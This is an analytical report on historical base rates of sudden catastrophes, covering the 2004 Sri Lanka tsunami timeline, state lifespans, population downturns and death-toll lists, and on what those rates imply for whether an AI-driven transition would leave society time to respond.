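# How often civilization-wide shocks left no time to adapt, and what that implies for an abrupt AI transition

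## What it means for a shock to leave no time to adapt

A shock is an event that seriously harms a large share of a society's people or institutions. Epidemics, foreign conquest, financial crashes and the cold years after a very large volcanic eruption have all done this. A shock is civilization-wide when it reaches most of one society at once, and global when it reaches most of the world. Some shocks built up over generations as people argued about what to do, but others did most of their damage before anyone could organize a response. How often each kind occurs matters to disaster planners and, in recent years, to the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), where some people fear a change too fast for governments, firms and households to adjust to.

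Disaster researchers attribute harm to the condition of a society as well as to the hazard. UNDRR's *Definition*, the standard wording of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, describes a disaster as serious disruption that arises when a hazardous event interacts with a society's exposure, vulnerability and capacity. It also separates slow-onset disasters, such as drought and epidemic disease, from sudden-onset ones, such as earthquakes. This distinction is useful, but speed of onset alone does not determine whether a society could have acted. An epidemic that takes months to peak can still be too fast for a country that needs years to make a vaccine.

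To settle it, one has to compare durations. General warning means knowing that a kind of event happens, without knowing when the next one will come; people who live on a fault line have it all their lives. Specific warning is a usable sign that this particular event is coming or has begun. Warning time runs from the first specific warning to the first serious harm, and onset time from the first serious harm to the peak of harm. Together they make up the available time. Response time is the time a society needs to put an effective countermeasure in place, "effective" meaning that it averts much of the harm still to come. A shock outruns adaptation when

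warning time + onset time < response time.

The sum does not include general warning, but a society that has it can shorten its response time in advance. Counting all of the onset time overstates the time available, since people killed by the first blow cannot use the hours that follow. A society that has too little time even by this count had no real chance to act.

### The 2004 tsunami by the clock

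The Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 makes a good worked example because people recorded nearly every stage to within minutes. It was not a civilization-wide shock for Sri Lanka, since it wrecked a coastal strip at most two kilometers deep and left the interior dry.

The earthquake struck off Sumatra at 6:59 a.m. Sri Lankan time, and the first wave reached Kalmunai, on Sri Lanka's east coast, 97 minutes later, at 8:36. The arrival time comes from a correction to *Tsunami Timeline* (2005), a record of who knew what when by the Sri Lankan policy institute LIRNEasia. Many accounts say the wave took three hours. LIRNEasia's *Tsunami lessons* (2005) rejects that figure as a basis for warnings because people who plan on it will be about an hour and a half late, though three hours without a wave might justify an all-clear.

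*Wave record and flow regimes of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami* (Gunatilaka, 2010) gives eyewitness times from around Sri Lanka for the rest of the morning. At Kalmunai the second wave was the strongest and came between about 8:55 and 9:15. On parts of the west coast the strongest wave did not arrive until 11:30. Since the east coast suffered worst, a fair estimate of the onset time is 20 to 40 minutes. *The upstream-downstream interface of Sri Lanka's tsunami early warning system* (Haigh, Sakalasuriya and colleagues, 2020) reports 31,187 dead and another 4,280 missing.

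None of the 97 minutes counted as warning time in Sri Lanka. Colombo had a report of the earthquake by 7:05, but hardly anyone there expected an earthquake 1,600 kilometers away to send a wave, so the report was not a usable sign. According to the geologist Dengler's *Remembering the Indian Ocean tsunami twenty years later* (2024), two scientists at the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii located the earthquake and recognized the danger in under 15 minutes. But in the center's log, which a reader posted under LIRNEasia's timeline, the 7:14 bulletin ruled out a threat to the Pacific, and no bulletin raised the possibility of a tsunami until 8:04, when one did so only for the area near the epicenter. A working link to Colombo might therefore have given Sri Lanka 82 minutes of warning by Dengler's account, but only 32 if the center had waited for the 8:04 bulletin. There was no link, and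 one of the two scientists told Sri Lanka's inquiry that the center had no telephone number or e-mail address for the country, according to the Sunday Observer's *The Boxing Day tragedy* (2014). The center learned that the wave was destructive at about 9:30 Sri Lankan time, from news reports of deaths in Sri Lanka.

Specialists knew of the general danger and had recommended a warning system for the Indian Ocean, as Smith (2006) notes in *Extreme Waves*. *Simulation of 2004 Tsunami Inundation in Galle City in Sri Lanka*, by Laknath, Josiah and colleagues, lists half a dozen tsunamis that reached Sri Lanka between 1762 and 1946. Yet Haigh and colleagues call the 2004 tsunami the country's first on record, which suggests that this history was not widely known.

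The response time in 2004 depended on more than the walk inland, which takes less than an hour. An evacuation also needs a warning system, which Haigh and colleagues divide into four parts: knowledge of the risk, monitoring, a way to pass the message on, and people able to act on it. Hawaii could supply some monitoring, but the rest took years to build. The United Nations ordered a regional system in early 2005, American and Japanese agencies provided a stopgap, and the full system was in place by 2011, according to UNESCO-IOC's *2024 Capacity Assessment of Tsunami Preparedness in the Indian Ocean* (2024).

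If the same wave came today, 27 national centers around the ocean could issue alerts within minutes of the earthquake (UN Geneva, 2024). According to Laknath and colleagues, the alert would take 5 to 11 minutes to reach Sri Lanka, officials would take 15 to 20 minutes to decide, and clearing the coast would take 25 to 45 minutes, judging by a national drill in 2010. Officials may also prefer to wait until the regional centers confirm a tsunami, which the head of the country's Disaster Management Centre estimates takes about 40 minutes (News 1st, *How Fast Can SL React to a Tsunami?*, 2025).

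| Case | Warning time | Onset time | Response time | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka in 2004 | none | 20–40 min | years | none |
| Sri Lanka now, acting on the first alert | 86–92 min | 20–40 min | 40–65 min | 41–92 min |
| Sri Lanka now, waiting for confirmation | 57 min | 20–40 min | 40–65 min | 12–57 min |

The margin in the bottom row is smaller than it looks because it includes the onset time, which doesn't help people in the path of the first wave. Without that time, a slow evacuation finishes eight minutes late.

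Drills probably also understate the response time. On 11 April 2012, a great earthquake off Sumatra set off a real alarm. *Successful monitoring of the 11 April 2012 tsunami* (Srinivasa Kumar, Nayak and colleagues, 2012) reports that India's center sent its first bulletin after 8 minutes, a forecast of threatened coasts after 12 and confirmation from sea-level instruments after 74. Sri Lanka was among the 23 countries that received its advisories, but accounts of the response there conflict. According to PreventionWeb's *Sri Lanka*, a news report from the following week, the weather department ordered people to higher ground within an hour, and more than 1,500 coastal communities emptied in under two. Samarajiva, the head of LIRNEasia, who felt the tremor and followed the official channels that afternoon, puts the evacuation order at 4:30 p.m., eleven minutes after the wave was predicted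 to reach Trincomalee. (He may have been describing the second warning, which followed an aftershock at 4:13.) The wave at Trincomalee was eight centimeters high. Even on the favorable account, warning took up to an hour and evacuation up to two, which could add up to more than the 97 minutes that the 2004 wave allowed. Sri Lanka would probably do far better today than in 2004, but it is less certain that it would clear the whole coast in time.

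People on Simeulue, an island off Sumatra close to the epicenter of the 2004 earthquake, had about eight minutes before the tsunami arrived. Of more than 75,000 people, seven died. *How an oral history saved thousands on Indonesia's Simeulue Island* (McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues, 2006) attributes this to stories about a tsunami in 1907, which taught the islanders to run to the hills after a strong earthquake. The shaking itself was a specific warning to them, and they could flee without waiting for anyone's authorization. In most of the places that Dengler's team studied on the Sumatran coast, 80 percent or more of the population died.

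So whether a shock leaves "no time" depends on both the event and the society it hits. After the same earthquake, 8 minutes was enough time for people on Simeulue to escape, but 97 minutes was not enough in Sri Lanka. Terrain explains part of the difference, because Simeulue has hills close to the shore and much of coastal Sri Lanka is flat, so the same folklore would have saved fewer people there. Staying ready to respond quickly is also a burden. Simeulue's villagers run uphill every two or three years, nearly always for nothing, and told Dengler that they regard it as practice. In Sri Lanka, Laknath and colleagues found that false alarms had eroded people's trust in evacuation orders.

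### Starting from past frequencies

To estimate how likely the next shock is to leave a society no time to adapt, forecasters need more than the score for one wave. They start with a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. They use the base rate as a prior, the probability they assign before weighing evidence specific to the case at hand.

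Suppose that on the day before the 2004 tsunami, someone in Colombo had wanted to estimate the odds of one. If the reference class is every tsunami known to have reached Sri Lanka, six in about 250 years, the base rate is about one every forty years. Most of those did little damage; the 1883 wave, from the eruption of Krakatau, raised the water at Galle by a meter and flooded nothing. If the class is waves on the scale of 2004, Gunatilaka gives a return period of 500 to 1,000 years, or longer. The choice of class therefore changes the prior by a factor of at least twelve. But whichever class they started from, anyone who understood the earthquake report that arrived at 7:05 the next day would have sharply raised their estimate.

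The psychologist Daniel Kahneman's experience on a textbook committee shows why a forecast should begin with the record of similar cases. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would take, and the answers ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average, yet his own written estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The book took eight more years, and the schools never used it.

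Kahneman, in *Beware the 'inside view'*, uses the episode to distinguish two ways of forecasting. With the inside view, the forecaster predicts from the details of the case, such as the plan, the chapters already written and the team's energy. With the outside view, the forecaster starts with a baseline from what happened in comparable cases, then adjusts it for what is known about this one. The inside view tends to fail because a project can go wrong in many ways, each too unlikely to plan for, but the chance that at least one of them happens is high. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, attribute the inside view to a strong tendency to treat problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

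Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke, and he defends the outside view only if the reference class is well chosen. An earlier version of the story, which *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* quotes, puts the chance of failure at 50 percent, not 40. A base rate drawn from one expert's memory is rough, as is one drawn from chronicles or fossils. Practitioners tend to use the outside view as a supplement. The American Planning Association, according to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, recommends reference class forecasts in addition to traditional methods.

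### How often, and what share

People who cite history on sudden catastrophe often confuse two numbers. The first is how many large shocks per year leave no time to adapt. The second is the fraction of large shocks that leave no time to adapt. If λ is the number of large shocks per year and q is that fraction, the first number is λ × q.

A society can have fewer shocks that leave no time to adapt, yet a higher chance that any given shock will be one of them. Suppose one society suffers one large shock a century, with an 80 percent chance that it comes too fast, while its neighbor suffers ten a century, each with a 10 percent chance. The two societies average almost the same number of shocks that come too fast, at 0.8 and 1 per century. But once people know a large shock is coming, those in the first society should expect to be overwhelmed, while those in the second should expect to cope.

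UNESCO-IOC counts 33 tsunamis in the Indian Ocean in the twenty years after the 2004 disaster, or about 1.7 a year. Six of them killed people, all in Indonesia, where tsunamis often start only minutes from shore. That means some 18 percent were deadly, or about 0.3 a year, though deadliness is only a rough proxy for arriving too fast. An insurer would want the yearly rate of deadly tsunamis, but a coastal mayor who has just felt the ground shake needs the share that are deadly, preferably the share among nearby earthquakes.

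The share of shocks that leave no time to adapt also changes as response times change. The historical record compares each shock with the society it hit, so a tsunami that counted as too fast in 2004 might not count today. Anyone applying a historical share today has to ask whether response times have since become shorter or longer.

### An abrupt AI transition

An abrupt AI transition is a change driven by advanced AI that causes harm sooner than society can put an effective countermeasure in place. The harm could be to people's lives, their livelihoods or the institutions that govern them, and the countermeasure might be a law, a technical safeguard or support for people whose work has gone. The definition sets no fixed speed, so a change spread over five years would be abrupt if the only effective remedy took ten, and a change within a month would not be if the remedy were already in place.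 Someone who doubts that AI will cause a large shock needs an estimate of how likely one is, while someone who already expects one needs to know what share of such shocks leave no time to adapt, and has to decide which past shocks to count.

There are three competing views of that record. The first is that great collapses are usually slow, so societies in trouble have mostly had years or generations to respond. The second is that sudden mass deaths, though rare in any one year, are frequent enough to plan for. The third is that past rates provide little evidence about a new kind of cause, such as advanced AI.

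## The view that great collapses are usually slow

Most of history's famous collapses look gradual. The Western Roman Empire, for example, took generations to fall. People who hold the slow view treat this pattern as a base rate. They therefore consider the collapse of a modern society within days or weeks a rare event, and think anyone who predicts one needs strong evidence.

### Dating the end of an empire

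The simplest version of the argument needs only an encyclopedia. For each empire, one looks up the last period in which it still flourished, usually just before a collapse or an invasion, and then the earliest and latest years that could reasonably count as its end. The gaps between these dates give a low and a high estimate of how long the decline took. In an informal tally of this kind, quick dissolution is clearly the exception. (Most of the great mass extinctions also seem to have lasted thousands of years or more.)

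Suppose the tally were nineteen slow declines for every quick one. A forecaster who used that as a prior would start with odds of 19 to 1 against a quick collapse. To reach even odds, the forecaster would need evidence nineteen times as likely to appear before a quick collapse as before a slow one. The argument therefore doesn't rule out sudden collapse, but predicting one would require strong evidence.

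In the same tally, declines appear to have become shorter over the centuries, though the data are weak. Plausible reasons for such a trend are that empires came into contact more often, faster economic growth let challengers overtake them sooner, and armies moved more quickly. If the trend is real, a prior based on all of history overstates how long a decline would take today.

A bigger problem is that the dating method makes declines look long. An empire might flourish under a great ruler, spend the next 150 years in middling health and then lose everything in a five-year war. The method would give it a decline of 155 years, though perhaps nothing in the first 150 pointed to the war. People living through those years might have had general warning of trouble but no specific warning of the war.

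How long Constantinople took to collapse depends on the dates chosen. Crusaders took the city in 1204 and the Turks took it in 1453, and *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (Curry, 2024) suggests that both might count as ends. Measured from a last flourishing before the crusade, the decline that ended in 1453 took at least 249 years, but the final siege lasted less than two months. The Byzantines had some warning, since their emperors had spent decades asking western Europe for help against the Turks, but they had nowhere near 249 years' notice that the city would fall in 1453.

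### How states age

Researchers have since assembled much larger datasets on how long states last. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes a list of start and end dates for more than 440 states over roughly 5,000 years. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied premodern states using survival analysis, a method that biologists apply to deaths and engineers to mechanical failures. They used 324 states from MOROS and, Curry reports, compared them with 291 polities in Seshat, a separate historical database.

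Survival analysis estimates the hazard, which is the chance that something that has lasted to a given age will end in the next year. If the hazard stays at a constant value *h*, the share of states that survive to age *t* is

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*),

and a state that is 200 years old is no closer to its end than one that is 20. An earlier study by Arbesman, which Kemp summarizes, found this ageless pattern in 42 ancient empires. Human beings are very different, with a risk of death that doubles every six or seven years. Scheffer and colleagues found something in between: the hazard rose steeply over a state's first two centuries and then leveled off.

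These figures measure how long states lasted rather than how long they took to collapse, so they support the slow view only indirectly. The risk of a state ending rises for two hundred years, which suggests that whatever weakens states works over generations. Scheffer and colleagues list environmental degradation, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions as possible causes. All of these build up slowly enough for a government to respond, at least in principle.

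The plateau is less encouraging, because after a state's second century its age no longer helps predict when it will end. Its rulers have a general warning for as long as the state survives, but the warning never tells them when the end will come.

A better specific warning may be critical slowing down, the tendency of a system near a tipping point to recover more slowly from each disturbance. Curry recounts that the Pueblo societies, maize farmers in what is now the southwestern United States, went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and that each recovery was slower than the one before. Archaeologists can see this pattern because they have nearly six centuries of evidence, but a Pueblo farmer in 1145 would have had two earlier recoveries to compare, both far beyond living memory.

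Kemp warns that many of the end dates are rough markers for processes that took decades, and that an "end" can mean anything from the loss of all political and economic institutions to a change of dynasty. Kemp also left out thirty polities, including the Maya and the Indus Valley civilization, because it was unclear whether they were states or because experts' estimates of their dates differed by decades. Leaving out cases with uncertain dates probably removed some of the slowest endings, so the dataset may understate how often states declined gradually.

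### How long populations stayed down

Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, measured how long population downturns lasted. They gathered archaeological radiocarbon dates from 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, covering 30,000 years. More dated material from a period suggests more people, or at least more human activity. For each region, they combined the dates into a curve and fitted a model of steady exponential growth to it. They counted a downturn wherever the curve fell below the model's range of chance variation.

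This gave them 154 downturns with a median length of 98 years. Forty-seven lasted 50 years or less, and 29 lasted more than 500. About a third cut activity by more than half. To measure recovery, the team compared three points on the curve: the level at the start of the downturn (*b*), the lowest level (*x*) and the level at the end (*e*). For a population still below its starting level at the end,

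resilience = 2(*b* − *x*) / [(*b* − *x*) + (*b* − *e*)] − 1.

A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. The median was 0.64, equivalent to recovering about 78 percent of the loss by the end of the downturn. Many populations never fully recovered because another downturn interrupted them.

Riris and colleagues mainly found that populations with more frequent downturns lost less in each one and recovered more. They speculate that survivors passed on what they had learned, much as the people of Simeulue did with their tsunami stories. If so, repeated shocks would tend to shorten response times. But their measure of frequency may create some of this correlation. For each downturn, they divide the region's running count of downturns by that downturn's length, so a short downturn scores as more "frequent" than a long one at the same place in the sequence. Short downturns also have less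 time to become deep. The result would be more convincing if they measured frequency only by the gaps between downturns.

Radiocarbon dating can't resolve short events, which limits what it can show about the speed of a collapse. Riris and colleagues dropped every downturn of ten years or less from their models because these were likely to be artifacts of the method. They also pooled dates from the same site that fell within 50 radiocarbon years of each other. If an epidemic killed a third of a region's people in one summer and the population took a century to grow back, their data would show a downturn of about a century. The median of 98 years is the time that populations spent below trend, including the recovery, whereas onset time stops at the peak of harm. The team also measured the time from the start of each downturn to its lowest point, which is closer to onset time and usually ran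 to decades, but the same limited resolution affects it.

So the study is good evidence that large setbacks lasted a long time. It is poor evidence that they began slowly.

### Sudden blows in long declines

Riris and colleagues cite the depopulation of the Americas after European contact as a well-known example of a slow decline, and across two continents it did take centuries. But in a single town, most of an epidemic's deaths could occur within weeks. The decline was slow only at the scale of the hemisphere, which, unlike a town, could not have organized a response.

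The researchers who study aging states expect the same mixture. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist who worked with Scheffer, describes droughts and other disasters as often "just triggers" whose effect depends on the society's internal dynamics. On this account, a state can grow fragile over two centuries and then fall to a drought or a coup that it would have survived when young. A government could have worked on the fragility as it developed, but the trigger might still leave no time to adapt.

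A long decline before most collapses means that societies usually had a long time to repair their defenses, if they had known they needed to. It does not mean that the final blow usually came with notice, so a forecaster cannot conclude from this base rate that there will be time to respond once the harm starts.

Another objection would apply even if every date were exact. Societies have the best chance of heading off slow threats, so the catastrophes that do happen may be mostly fast. Suppose a society faces 90 slow threats and 10 fast ones, and averts 95 percent of the slow ones but only 20 percent of the fast. It then suffers 4.5 slow catastrophes and 8 fast ones, so fast threats cause almost two-thirds of the catastrophes despite being only a tenth of the threats. A planner might also put fast threats first because a slow decline leaves time to deal with it later.

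Fallen empires fit this argument poorly, because they had generations to respond to their decline and collapsed anyway. Perhaps nobody recognized the danger, or the people who could have acted benefited from the status quo. The argument works only if modern societies are much better than ancient ones at dealing with slow trouble. That seems right for famine and infectious disease, where governments now have weather stations, vaccines and international aid, but it is harder to be confident about inequality or feuding elites. If modern societies are no better at handling those, slow decline remains a serious danger, and having a long time to respond is less reassuring than the slow view suggests.

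### Technologies that spread over decades

A newer version of the slow view is about technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to go through the same stages as earlier general-purpose technologies, with a limit on how fast each stage can happen. A review of their work in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with law firms. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and the widespread adoption of that tool by law firms is diffusion.

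New technologies have spread slowly in the past mainly because people had to reorganize their work. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam brought productivity gains only after 1830, according to the IMF (2025). Until then, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to matter much. In *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson tells Krugman that American companies began installing electric motors in the 1880s but saw no big gains for another 30 to 40 years. The gains came once companies had reorganized their business around the new technology.

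If AI follows this course, its effects will arrive slowly even if the technology improves very fast. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), arguing that benefits and risks both arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. They expect companies, regulators and users to have many chances to step in after a system is developed and before it causes harm. In this report's terms, they expect the available time to be long.

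### How fast people and firms are taking up AI

The adoption figures for 2026 partly support each side. By May, 62 percent of people in the United States used generative AI at work or in their personal lives, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* Slides that Narayanan presented in 2025 had put the figure at 40 percent. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* ranks AI among the fastest-spreading technologies in history and finds that technology adoption in general has been speeding up.

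Intensive use is much rarer. About a quarter of the users in the Stanford figures use AI every day, or roughly one person in six overall. In Narayanan's slides, generative AI assisted with 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Two surveys show use at work still rising toward 50 percent, but a third shows it falling.

Firms look more like the factories of the 1890s. In a survey from November 2025 to January 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found 18 percent of firms using AI in at least one business function, and firms expected this to reach 22 percent within six months. Weighted by employment, the share was 32 percent, because large firms were more likely to use AI. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three functions or fewer. In a separate mid-2026 survey of senior executives in seven countries, only 4 percent of firms, on balance, expected to go from using no AI to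 using some over the next three years, Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports.

The low figures for current use are better evidence than executives' forecasts, which are not a strong guide to a technology that keeps changing. The usage figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between deployment, when a product becomes available, and diffusion, when people change how they work because of it. They suggest that harms that depend on most firms reorganizing, such as the loss of whole occupations, would take years at least.

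The same guide also has an example that points the other way. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically, and the use of thinking models rose dramatically. One company had changed a default, so users did not have to learn anything or reorganize their work. Narayanan and Kapoor concede more broadly that gradual rollout used to give people time to adjust to a technology, and that AI companies now release new capabilities to everyone at once.

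The LessWrong essay *ai is not normal technology* disputes the comparison between AI and personal computers. It argues that AI is more like smartphones, search engines and social media, and that these took off in years, not decades. It also points out that a change that starts gradually can speed up. If the comparison with smartphones is right, the time available to adapt might be closer to five years than to forty.

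Average adoption matters less for harms that a few users can cause by themselves. The typical factory took decades to benefit from electricity because it had to be rebuilt, but a group that used AI to attack a power grid would not have to wait for the typical firm to adopt it. The record of how past technologies spread is therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly AI might change employment, but a poor guide to how quickly someone might misuse it.

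Even for the slow harms, slow diffusion helps only if society responds faster than the technology spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, as an example of how institutions hold back adoption. But the same institutions would often have to write new rules or retrain workers. Their inertia gives society more time to respond but also slows the response, so it's not obvious that society ends up with more time to spare.

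The authors' main reservation is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that produces better AI systems. In their 2025 guide they doubted that it would lead to superintelligence, because better technical design would not remove the obstacles outside the laboratory, but they admitted in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026, Narayanan (2026) was describing the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* as correct "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organizational change to set the pace, but they have made measuring progress toward self-improvement a research priority. In their first trials, which they plan to repeat regularly as the models improve, expert reviewers rejected the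 papers that leading AI agents wrote from open-ended research.

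## The view that sudden mass deaths are frequent enough to plan for

The worst epidemics, wars and famines have each killed a noticeable share of humanity within a few years, though empires may take centuries to weaken. Some forecasters use these mass deaths as their reference class and argue that another is likely enough within a few decades to justify preparing for it.

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, counts past catastrophes to argue that sudden mass deaths are frequent enough to plan for. He estimates the risk from how often catastrophes have happened because he thinks most stories about future ones are too specific to be probable.

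### Seventeen catastrophes

Steinhardt wrote a script that collected Wikipedia's lists of major wars, forced labor, famines, epidemics and natural disasters. He left out genocides, because most took place during wars and the war tolls already include them, and technological disasters, because they killed far fewer people. He then divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. By this measure, 85 events killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 episodes of forced labor and 3 natural disasters. (The Taiping Rebellion in China appears twice, once as a war and once as a famine.)

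Steinhardt's draft *Base Rates for Catastrophe* lists seventeen "strict" catastrophes, each of which killed at least 1 percent of humanity in less than a decade. Its table ranks them by share killed, but the list below is in order of date.

| Event | Years | Share of humanity killed | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin's wars of unification, China | 230–221 BC | 1.0% | War |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–549 | 14.9% | Epidemic |
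| An Lushan Rebellion, China | 755–763 | 4.6% | War |
| Great Famine, Europe | 1315–1317 | 1.7% | Famine |
| Chinese famine | 1333–1337 | 1.3% | Famine |
| Black Death | 1346–1353 | 27.2% | Epidemic |
| Smallpox in Mexico | 1519–1520 | 1.3% | Epidemic |
| Cocoliztli epidemic, Mexico | 1545–1548 | 1.7% | Epidemic |
| Deccan famine, India | 1630–1632 | 1.4% | Famine |
| Great Bengal famine | 1769–1773 | 1.2% | Famine |
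| Chalisa famine, India | 1783–1784 | 1.2% | Famine |
| Doji bara famine, India | 1789–1793 | 1.2% | Famine |
| Famines in India, China, Brazil and elsewhere | 1876–1879 | 1.2% | Famine |
| Famines in east-central China | 1907–1911 | 1.3% | Famine |
| World War I | 1914–1918 | 1.1% | War |
| Spanish flu | 1918–1920 | 2.2% | Epidemic |
| World War II | 1939–1945 | 3.1% | War |

Steinhardt's text describes these as five wars, eight famines and four epidemics, but the table lists four wars and five epidemics. The slip does not affect the rates.

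### From a list to a rate

Eleven of the seventeen began after 1500. That is an average of one every 48 years over the 523 years to 2023, or about a 2 percent chance each year.

For deadlier events, Steinhardt fitted a rule to the list: frequency falls in proportion to severity, so an event ten times as deadly is ten times as rare. If *F*(*r*) is the number of events per year that kill at least a share *r* of humanity, the rule is roughly

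*F*(*r*) = 0.0002 / *r*.

This rule gives 0.02 events a year that kill 1 percent and 0.002 a year, or one every 500 years, that kill 10 percent. It breaks down below 1 percent, predicting 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1 percent, whereas Steinhardt found 0.08. It must also break down for the largest events, since it implies human extinction about once every 5,000 years. Steinhardt's estimate from the fossil record is about one extinction per species per million years.

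A direct count gives a lower rate for the deadliest events. Only the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian exceed 10 percent in the table, and both struck before 1500. Two events in about 2,000 years is a rate of 0.1 percent a year, half the fitted figure.

The discrepancy probably comes from mixing two periods. Steinhardt took the 2 percent rate from the years since 1500, but he took the slope of the rule from the whole list. The list has only six events before 1500, about one every 290 years. If the true rate was as high then as it has been since, some thirty of the smaller catastrophes are missing. Adding them would leave two events above 10 percent out of 47 instead of two out of 17, and the fitted rate would fall to about 0.1 percent. (This assumes that nobody has overlooked another Black Death.)

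To turn an annual rate λ into a chance over *t* years, one can use

chance of at least one event = 1 − e^(−λ*t*).

Steinhardt multiplies the annual rate by the number of years, which closely approximates the chance of at least one event when the result is small. But at 2 percent a year over 25 years, the result is 0.5, which is the expected number of events. The chance of at least one is 39 percent.

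| Deaths as a share of humanity | Basis for the rate | Rate per year | Chance in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 11 events since 1500 | 2% | 39% |
| At least 10% | Steinhardt's fitted rule | 0.2% | 5% |
| At least 10% | 2 events in 2,000 years | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| At least 10% | Black Death only | 0.05% | 1.2% |

Two events are too few to show which of the lower rows is right. Even if the record were perfect, two events in 2,000 years would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.36 percent a year.

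But the case for planning does not depend on the choice. Ten percent of today's population is more than 800 million people. A 0.1 percent annual chance of losing that many averages out to more than 800,000 deaths a year. That is more than malaria causes, and governments already consider malaria worth a large effort.

### How solid are the death tolls?

Steinhardt warns that many of the historical numbers are based on guesswork. Fabiano (2023), in *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*, checked Wikipedia's highest tolls for the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu against specialist research, and found them several times too high. Steinhardt's figures are lower than Wikipedia's highest tolls but still well above Fabiano's.

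For the Black Death, Fabiano starts with the common estimate that a third of Europeans died, which comes to 5.5 percent of humanity. A similar death rate across the Middle East and North Africa adds 1.5 percent. Records from Asia are nearly absent, so Fabiano assumes that China alone suffered half of Europe's death rate, which adds another 3 percent. That assumption accounts for almost a third of Fabiano's total of 10 percent, compared with 27.2 percent in Steinhardt's table.

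Historians disagree even more about the Plague of Justinian. Steinhardt's toll of 39 million matches the geometric mean of 15 million and 100 million. *Modeling the Justinianic Plague* attributes that range to "maximalists", who think the plague killed that many people within a few years. A recent review, *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, applies the same range to the whole pandemic, which came back in waves until 750. Steinhardt's table ends the plague in 549, so some of the deaths it counts may have occurred in later decades.

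Mordechai, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019), in *The Justinianic Plague*, concluded that several independent kinds of evidence about population and the economy do not fit a death toll in the tens of millions. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports an estimate of 5.6 million deaths in the first wave, or about 2 percent of humanity. If the low estimates are right, the Black Death is the only event that might have killed more than 10 percent of humanity, and on Fabiano's figures it only just did.

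The 2 percent rate for smaller catastrophes is also sensitive to errors in the death tolls, because eight of the eleven events since 1500 killed between 1.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's population. If every toll were 30 percent lower, only World War II, the Spanish flu and the cocoliztli epidemic would remain, and the rate would drop to 0.6 percent a year. The Spanish flu would also fall below the 1 percent cutoff under Fabiano's preferred toll of 17.5 million. Higher tolls would add events. The Great Chinese Famine of 1959–1961 killed 29 million people out of 2.97 billion, by the figures in Steinhardt's working notes, and missed the list by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

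The list is also subject to reporting bias, because records cover some events better than others. Steinhardt noticed that catastrophes of every kind seem to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. He thinks this reflects better records, since improvements in farming should have made famines rarer. The table has no events from the Americas before the Spanish arrived, or centered on India before 1630.

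Researchers often use such lists without allowing for these gaps. *Climate and society in long-term perspective* (Van Bavel, Curtis and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies in leading journals that drew statistics from historical datasets on war, plague and harvests. Sixteen did not discuss the limitations of the documents behind the data, and thirteen did not consider how missing regions might affect the results.

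Modern records have similar problems. *Specific Biases*, from the international disaster database EM-DAT, notes that the database covers epidemics less well than other hazards and that high-impact disasters are better reported. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) examines a leading dataset on conflicts since 1989 and describes the size of its reporting bias as largely unknown. It suggests that the best estimates for events with more than 23,000 deaths are slightly too high on average. If older records also missed small disasters and exaggerated large ones, they would make the worst events look too common relative to the rest.

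### The calm since 1950

No event has met Steinhardt's strict definition since 1945. His looser list, with a threshold of 0.1 percent, also has fewer events in the second half of the twentieth century than in the first: famines fell from nine to one, major wars from five to one, and epidemics from two to one. COVID-19 followed in 2019. Steinhardt credits better food production and storage for the decline in famines, and American dominance for the decline in wars. He expects the improvement in food to last but is less sure that the peace will.

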